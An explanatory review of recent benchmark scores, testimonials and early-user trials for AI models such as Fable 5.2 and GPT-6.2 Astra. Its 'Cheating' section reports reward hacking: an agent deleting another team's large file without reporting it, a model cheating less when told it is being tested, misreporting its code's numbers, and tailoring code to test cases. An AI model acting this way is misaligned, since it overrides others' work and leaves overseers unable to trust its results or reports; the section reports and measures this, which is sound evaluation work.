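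Artificial Analysis has tested language models on physical robot arms in its own laboratory. On this test, AA-Robotics v0.1, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79, the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 78 and Fable 5.2 scored 75. That reverses the order of the top two models on the Intelligence Index. The test is an early preview, and models from both companies can already do most of its basic tasks, so the scores are weak evidence of which models would do better on hard ones. Artificial Analysis is adding more difficult tasks.

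A newer test measures whether models learn from practice. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, in which models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. A model practises each task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The Intelligence Index has no equivalent, since models start each of its tasks from scratch.

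Outside evidence supports the claim that general models have caught up with specialised ones. Playground, a company that evaluates robot systems, combines several robot benchmarks in its Robot Intelligence Index. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models now hold the first two places, ahead of every dedicated system. Playground credits GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 with speeding up progress. By its measure, relative capability grew more than ninefold in three months, after growing 2.4-fold in the year to August. On five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% over the same three months, though most tasks with real robots remain unsolved.

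### 3D scenes and coding agents

AA-3D tests how well models build interactive 3D scenes. Human graders compare the results, and Artificial Analysis turns their choices into Elo ratings. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 was first on 10 November with 1271. The test had 55 tasks, and Fable 5.2's rating had a 95% interval of 1246 to 1297. A week later, GPT-6.2 Astra entered at 1318, above that interval.

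On the conventional Elo scale, a 47-point lead means graders would prefer GPT-6.2 Astra's scene about 57% of the time. If GPT-6.2 Astra's interval is as wide as Fable 5.2's, the lead is slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

Fable 5.2 is 69 points ahead of Opus 5.5 on AA-3D, so graders would choose Fable's scene about 60% of the time. By contrast, Mowshowitz reported a small advantage for Opus 5.5 on AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA.

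The Coding Agent Index measures a model together with the programming tool it runs in. In September, Fable 5.1 led with 70 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra scored 67 in OpenAI's Codex, according to Artificial Analysis. A programmer can use these scores to compare the two combinations, but not to determine how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the tool.

The November article gives no Coding Agent Index score for Fable 5.2. The model's gains on FrontierCode suggest that it would beat its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on this index too, but a new model can also lose ground. GPT-6.2 Sol lost three points in November, mainly because it more often left key facts out of its answers to questions about code. GPT-6.2 Astra did not improve on GPT-6 Astra, although it gained five points on the Intelligence Index. If the September scores still apply, GPT-6.2 Astra is about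 three points behind Fable 5.1.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, by a method like that of the Progress Index.

The method can place a model that has taken only some of its tests, while the Intelligence Index needs results on all nine of its own and gives them fixed weights. Because the method adjusts for the tests' difficulty, a developer gains nothing by skipping the hard ones, even though doing so would raise a simple average of the available scores.

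The two methods also differ in how they count gains. A weighted average counts a ten-point gain the same anywhere on the scale. In the common formula above, with *a* set to 1, raising a score from 50% to 60% takes an increase in ability of 0.41, while raising it from 85% to 95% takes 1.21, about three times as much.

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change that improves the uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. A Bayesian model produces a range of plausible abilities for each AI model, with a probability for each part of the range. For example, if one model leads by two points and the standard error of the difference is also two, the leader has about an 84% chance of being more capable, which the ranking alone would not show.

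Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra received an overall score of 166 from Epoch AI, Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Each two-point gap is a tenth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models used to set the scale. In Epoch AI's separate scores by subject, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

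This near tie falls between the results from two versions of the Intelligence Index. Fable 5.1 clearly led GPT-6 Astra on version 4.1.1 and clearly trailed it on version 5. Epoch AI's software score put Fable 5.1 ahead, as did the Coding Agent Index.

According to Hong's summary, two of the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own work top the capabilities index. From the title, these are evidently Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the same two models that lead the Intelligence Index, but the summary does not give their order or scores. Both should have about 166 or more, unless a recalculation has moved the scale.

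### Cheating

Most tests in the Intelligence Index grade only the result, not how a model behaves while it works. But FrontierCode gives no credit when a model looks up the solution, and AutomationBench-AA penalises models for breaking guardrails.

The security company Gray Swan measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job, in one of the 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

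Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private and averages the cheating rates across them:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the two Claude models come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which ranks four OpenAI models ahead of them. Gray Swan tested 20 models in all.

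GPT-6.2 Astra cheated about a fifth as often as Fable 5.2, but the gap may depend on very few scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4.0%, almost exactly Fable 5.2's. The gap between these two models and the worst ones can't come from so few scenarios, because a model must cheat in at least 13 to have a rate above 50%.

#### Whether the model recognises a test

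A low cheating rate is less reassuring if a model behaves better when it can tell that someone is testing it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found signs of this two days after the release. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in a honeypot, an environment that offers an obvious opportunity to cheat. When the instructions began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

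Across all environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Gray Swan found the same rate for both models. One possible explanation is that Fable 5.2 recognises some honeypots without being told. Otherwise, peralice found it similar to Opus 5.5, making false or exaggerated reports and exploiting weak grading about as often. In some runs, Fable 5.2 said its solution used slightly different numbers from those in its code, which hid a real difference in what the code did. The post calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days.

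In the one experiment that bears on the Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 that had flaws a model could exploit. It tailored its code to the test cases and did much of the work outside the part of the program that the test timed. The experiment used a harder target than the official task, so it does not show that the model cheated in Artificial Analysis's run. A false success on one of the 66 tasks would add about 0.15 points to the index. Creating a three-point lead would take many such cases, but they would be hard to spot in a score that counts only successes.

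### Anthropic's alignment assessment

The 264-page system card contains Anthropic's own assessment of the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers and users intend. The tests cover cheating during training, reactions to impossible tasks, escapes from sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain a model), honesty, and bias in the model's own favour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the model.

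Anthropic rates the overall risk from misalignment as "low", and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. The rating is a judgement based on many kinds of evidence, not a benchmark score, and no comparable figure exists for GPT-6.2 Astra. It is one step worse than Anthropic's earlier rating of "very low". In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating did not improve with Fable 5.2, although the model's capability scores were higher.

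Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic's judgment that the new model had not crossed a threshold for risks from autonomous AI. He cited an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI already speeds up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and perhaps as much as 3.

### Where the rankings agree and clash

Fable 5.2 also scored higher than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on most other benchmarks, but the size of its lead varied. It scored twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index and only a tenth higher on the Intelligence Index.

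The grading can explain much of that difference. Suppose a freelance project has ten requirements, the work must meet all of them, and a model meets each one independently with a probability of 86%. It would succeed on 22% of projects. With a probability of 91.5%, it would succeed on 41%. A modest gain in reliability can thus nearly double the score on an all-or-nothing test, and only part of the Intelligence Index is graded that way.

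Whether Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher depends on the task. GPT-6.2 Astra's leads on AA-3D and AA-Robotics probably reflect skills that the index leaves out, since none of its nine tests involves building a 3D scene or moving a robot arm. Artificial Analysis ran both models on both tests, so differences between laboratories cannot explain the leads. It does not give the effort settings, which may have contributed. With models this close, some tests will also rank them differently by chance. If one model were better overall and had an 80% chance of scoring higher on each test, it would lead on all of five independent tests only about a third of the time.

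Fable 5.2 scored 3.4 points lower on FrontierCode at max effort than at the lower xhigh setting. DoNews reports two possible explanations from Anthropic: at higher effort, the model may gather more context than a routine task needs and deliberate too much, or it may run out of time. A model that turns a two-line fix into a large rewrite can fail a test of whether maintainers would accept the change. The index uses results at max. If Artificial Analysis found the same drop, running FrontierCode at xhigh would add about half a point to Fable 5.2's total.

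The AA-Briefcase results conflict only because of how the work was graded. Fable 5.2 met the written requirements more often than Opus 5.5, as Franzen points out, but lost slightly more of the head-to-head comparisons. This evidence favors Fable 5.2 for a company that needs every item on a checklist covered, and Opus 5.5 for one that cares more about the overall impression.

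## What customers, early users and Anthropic report from use

Anthropic, its customers and early users have described work that Fable 5.2 did outside any benchmark, including tasks the Intelligence Index doesn't cover, such as trading research and electronic device design. These accounts are harder to assess than a score because the person reporting the work usually chose the task.

### Jump Trading, Balyasny and Box

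Jump Trading is a Chicago proprietary trading firm, meaning it trades with its own money. Risk.net's profile *Jump* counted it among the biggest and most mysterious of these firms. Its founders avoided interviews, and its website was almost empty. Balyasny is a hedge fund, which invests money for clients. It manages about $37 billion, up from about $16 billion in May 2022, according to *Hedge fund Balyasny is closed to new money* (Butcher, 2026). Box stores and manages companies' documents and sells AI tools for working with them.

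All three are relevant to Anthropic's claims about finance and knowledge work. Anthropic says on its product page that Fable 5.2 brings deep reasoning to quantitative finance and builds reports "that could take a week of effort". But no test in the page's table covers trading or investment. The closest is AA-Briefcase, which sets one of its four projects in banking operations. A trading firm that had measured the model on its own research could supply some of the missing evidence.

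Document work is better covered. Fable 5.2 scored 66.1% on AA-Briefcase's written criteria, compared with 61.2% for Opus 5.5. It narrowly beat Gemini 4 Carbon in chart reading, 73.4% to 72.5%. Box could show whether these leads hold on the untidy files that companies keep.

The three names are evidence of interest in the model, but not of its performance. They don't show which tasks each firm tried, how often the results were good enough, or whether the firm tested the model before release or pays for it now.

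Balyasny at least employs people who could run a serious comparison. *Balyasny's new AI fellowship program could get you a job* (McMurray, 2026) describes a program that places AI specialists with the fund's central AI team for a few months, then with individual trading teams for three months at a time, where they build tools for the portfolio manager.

The fund's returns can't replace such a comparison. Butcher reports that Balyasny lost 3.4% before fees in October, but that was before Fable 5.2 came out in November, and any later gain or loss will have many causes besides the model.

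Market forecasts are a difficult test, even for a careful firm. The software directory TrustList lists June 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. If a firm asked for a forecast of prices in March 2026, the model might repeat prices from its training data instead of predicting them. Only forecasts of events after the cutoff are a fair test, and a firm needs many of them. A model that predicts the direction of a price correctly 52% of the time could be valuable to a trader, but it would take about 2,500 independent forecasts for that result to be two standard errors better than a coin toss.

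Firms with confidential information also have to consider that Anthropic, by default, keeps Fable users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Anthropic is preparing a system that would monitor data held on the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without Anthropic retaining their data.

### The value of a testimonial

A customer's statement can show that a firm tried a model on real work and was willing to publicly vouch for the result. It may also reveal a use that no benchmark designer had thought of. But the vendor selects the statements, and few include a failure count or a comparison with another model.

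A vendor can produce an impressive page of testimonials just by choosing which customers to quote. If 40 firms tried a new model that was no better than the old one, and each formed a preference by chance, about 20 would prefer the new one, and the vendor could quote ten of them without saying anything false.

Mowshowitz judged that an AI had written the testimonials for this release, though he found them "scarier and more substantial" than they used to be. The first ones were about Mythos 5.2, which firms praised for finding problems that other models miss and for understanding what the user wants. Those comments may not apply to Fable 5.2, particularly in cybersecurity, where Fable's safeguards may block the same requests.

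TechRadar's headline *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* quotes a typical testimonial. "Staff" is a rank above senior engineer at many software companies, so this is high praise. But an engineer who says this might mean that the model writes excellent code or that it argues well about design, and neither meaning provides a number for comparing Fable 5.2 with a rival model.

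Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, about the earlier Fable 5, provides a more useful kind of customer evidence. It features Nate Schmidt, an engineer at Cursor, which makes a coding agent. Cursor offers models from every major developer as well as its own, and Schmidt compares them on long, real engineering problems. He also studies what makes a programmer quietly switch to another model mid-task.

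Switching is a good measure because it captures dissatisfaction that nobody would put in a testimonial. But a programmer may leave a model because it is slow or expensive rather than because its code is bad. Anthropic calls Cursor an "unusually neutral judge". That is fair when Cursor is choosing between outside developers, but Cursor also sells its own model, and Anthropic chose which customer to feature.

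### Anthropic's demonstrations

Anthropic's launch announcement lists several achievements from pre-release testing: progress on robotics tests, a formal proof, two physics results, three electronic devices and several software migrations. Outsiders can check some of these much more fully than others.

#### Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor. Anthropic's models formalised the proof, which means they wrote out every step in a language that a computer program can check.

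The proof is easier to verify than the physics, the devices or the migrations. Anyone with the files can run the checking program without trusting the model or Anthropic. A mathematician then only has to confirm that the final statement is Fermat's theorem and that the proof adds no assumptions.

The speed is harder to interpret because Anthropic had already published the first complete computer-checked proof in September. Dozens of AI agents wrote that one in 11 days under a single researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Thirty hours is about nine times as fast, but some of the gain may come from what the researchers learned the first time about dividing up the work.

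Jobs that take 30 hours can also differ greatly in size. At the speed Artificial Analysis measured, one agent writing nonstop for 30 hours would produce about 11 million tokens, costing about $445. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand agents, and the output of a thousand agents writing for the same 30 hours would cost about $445,000. In its launch summary, Anthropic gives the hours but not the number of agents or how much a person guided them.

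#### Two problems about black holes

Mowshowitz links to the two papers on the physics results. One is about the Hawking–Page transition, the temperature above which a black hole is more stable than a hot gas in a universe with a certain kind of curved space. The paper studies the transition at weak coupling, where the particles in an equivalent quantum theory interact only slightly.

The other paper is about the modular bootstrap, a method that uses symmetry to work out which two-dimensional quantum theories can exist. Physicists use such theories to describe black holes in simplified models of gravity. The paper's "spinless" version ignores the spin of the theory's states.

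A specialist can follow the derivations and repeat the calculations without access to the model, though this takes much longer than running a proof checker. Mowshowitz writes that the model solved one of the problems "working largely anonymously", presumably a slip for "autonomously". If so, people probably helped more with the other one.

Two solved problems are good evidence of what the model can do at its best, however many others it failed on. Estimating how often it would help a physicist also requires knowing how many problems it tried, because two successes in three attempts would have very different implications for a research budget than two in 300.

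#### Devices and software migrations

Anthropic says that its models designed three working electronic devices from scratch. This is a demanding test, because one wrong connection can make a circuit fail. Outsiders could repeat the result by building the devices, as someone presumably did for Anthropic, if they had the circuit diagrams, the parts lists and any software that runs on the devices. The phrase "from scratch" doesn't specify how detailed the original request was or whether engineers corrected earlier designs that failed.

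The migrations are the hardest to check. A migration moves a program to a new language, database or platform without changing what it does. Anthropic says the models "helped our engineers complete otherwise-infeasible software migrations", so the engineers did some of the work. An outsider can't inspect the result if the code is private, and "infeasible" is a judgement about what the engineers could have managed without the models. Stripe's earlier statement about Fable 5 was more informative because it gave the program's size, the time the model took and an estimate of how long a team would have needed.

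TechRadar says in its headline that the new models have already built an operating system from scratch. How impressive this is depends on the system's size. A student can write a small operating system of several thousand lines of code for a university course, while the core of Linux has tens of millions.

### Mollick's trials

The most detailed account by an early user is *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about AI, used the model before its public release. Unlike most testimonials, his account includes his prompts and the points where he had to step in.

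His title refers to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he defines here as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. The definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. He points out that it also leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important areas of many tasks.

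Mollick owns a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick, and he asked Fable 5.2 to turn it into a game console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions existed. The model studied the keyboard's two companion apps to learn how to change the key colours and detect knob and joystick movements, and then wrote six games. It succeeded on the first try with no help. This is some independent support for Anthropic's claims about hardware, although working out how an existing device works differs from designing a new one.

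Mollick then told the model to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year while taking no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales reps about park and water projects before the projects went out to bid. To produce the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 city and county governments. Mollick said he would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had given him the plan at the end of a semester.

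Mollick stopped before the business opened, partly because he worried that it would take customers' money and give them too little in return, so the trial tested planning but not management. The model estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success. Mollick thought he could make a real attempt with a few hours of human work a week. Three hours a week would be 156 hours a year, compared with the four hours he had asked for.

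Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for an engaging version of a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. The original had about 6,000 pages of reading, and Mollick wanted the new version to teach people about poetry. Fable 5.2 built a website covering all 35 major works on the list and annotated the poems with what Auden had written about them elsewhere. It had other agents criticise the text and compare its claims with the sources. Mollick checked the result himself and with other AI models and found no major errors.

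Mollick's complaints in this trial are about taste. The first version was an accurate but joyless 15-week course with tests, and he told the model it was "a brutal slog through the most boring webpages". The next was a children's game about ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, the model wrote confident readings without accounting for what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes but had identified none of them unprompted. Mollick was unsure whether to blame the model's weakness, a difference in taste or his own instructions.

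Although the errors were few, that last failing matters because a user who knows or cares less about poetry than Mollick would have accepted the first version. Using the model therefore also requires an expert to spend time reading the work and objecting to it.

Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the examples convincing assuming Mollick was honest, which he thought was a fair assumption. He couldn't repeat any of them because he couldn't afford to use Fable for more than a few minutes at a time. The price means that fewer independent people can check what early users report.

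### Mowshowitz's everyday use

Mowshowitz sees little gain over Opus 5.5 in ordinary use and compares Fable 5.2 to a bazooka, the right tool only occasionally. He considers either model a good default for people who stay within their usage limits, and would switch to Fable 5.2 for work he might previously have given to OpenAI's Astra. He also suggests that programmers retry prompts that tell a model to read a whole project and fix everything.

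His one firm criticism is that Opus 5.5 is "actively better" at editing, and he runs it at max effort unless he is in a hurry. He is a professional writer who edits long posts every week, so he knows this work well, but this is one person's preference, and he knew which model had produced each edit.

### How the accounts fit the ranking

Mowshowitz's experience is compatible with the index, as the formula behind the Progress Index shows. Suppose one model has an ability of 0, a better one has 0.5, and *a* is 1. On easy tasks, with a difficulty of −4, they would succeed 98.2% and 98.9% of the time, a difference of about one task in 140. On tasks with a difficulty of 0.25, they would succeed 44% and 56% of the time, a difference of about one task in eight. Artificial Analysis chooses hard tests because they show differences between models, but most people's daily requests are easy.

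The scores also give some support to the complaints about taste. Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead on AA-Briefcase, where judges compare finished work, and the graders in Anthropic's biology exercise criticised the judgement of Mythos 5.2. Mollick's boring website and Mowshowitz's preference in editing are further evidence. Each piece of evidence is weak by itself, but together they make it likely that Fable 5.2's advantage is smallest where quality is a matter of taste.

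Users and testers also run the model under different conditions. According to TrustList, the default effort setting is "high", two steps below the "max" setting used for the score of 65. In Anthropic's apps, the model receives a set of standing instructions called a system prompt. Mowshowitz links to a copy attributed to the pseudonymous user Pliny that is 950,000 characters long, which could take up about a quarter of the text Fable 5.2 can handle at once. Someone disappointed by the model in an app may therefore be judging a rather different product from the one Artificial Analysis measured.

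### A trial on a firm's own work

A company could settle the disagreement for its own purposes by having judges compare the models' work without knowing which model produced it. If Mowshowitz is right, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 should do about equally well on routine tasks, and Fable 5.2 should do much better on hard ones.

The firm would first draw tasks at random from its recent records, so that nobody could pick only those that make a good story. Before running either model, staff would mark each task as routine or hard, for example by how long it had taken a person. Both models would then get the same files, tools and instructions, and run at the effort settings the firm expects to use. If a request was blocked, the firm would count the fallback model's answer, since that is what it would receive in normal use.

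Two employees who normally approve this kind of work would judge the results in random order, with the models' names removed. They would decide whether they could use each piece as it stood and record how many minutes it took to check. The firm would also record the cost. It should choose its main measure in advance, because if it compares enough measures, it will find one that favours either model by chance.

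Only tasks on which one model succeeds and the other fails help show which model is better. Suppose this happens on 20 of 100 tasks, and Fable 5.2 wins 15 of them while Opus 5.5 wins five. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. A 13–7 split, a lead of six percentage points, would not show which model is better, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

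The firm would need about 220 tasks for a six-point lead to reach two standard errors, and roughly twice as many to have a good chance of detecting a true lead of that size. Mowshowitz's prediction covers routine and hard tasks separately, so each group needs enough tasks of its own. Running 220 tasks on both models at max effort would cost about $8,000 at the index's cost per task, probably less than the reviewers' time.
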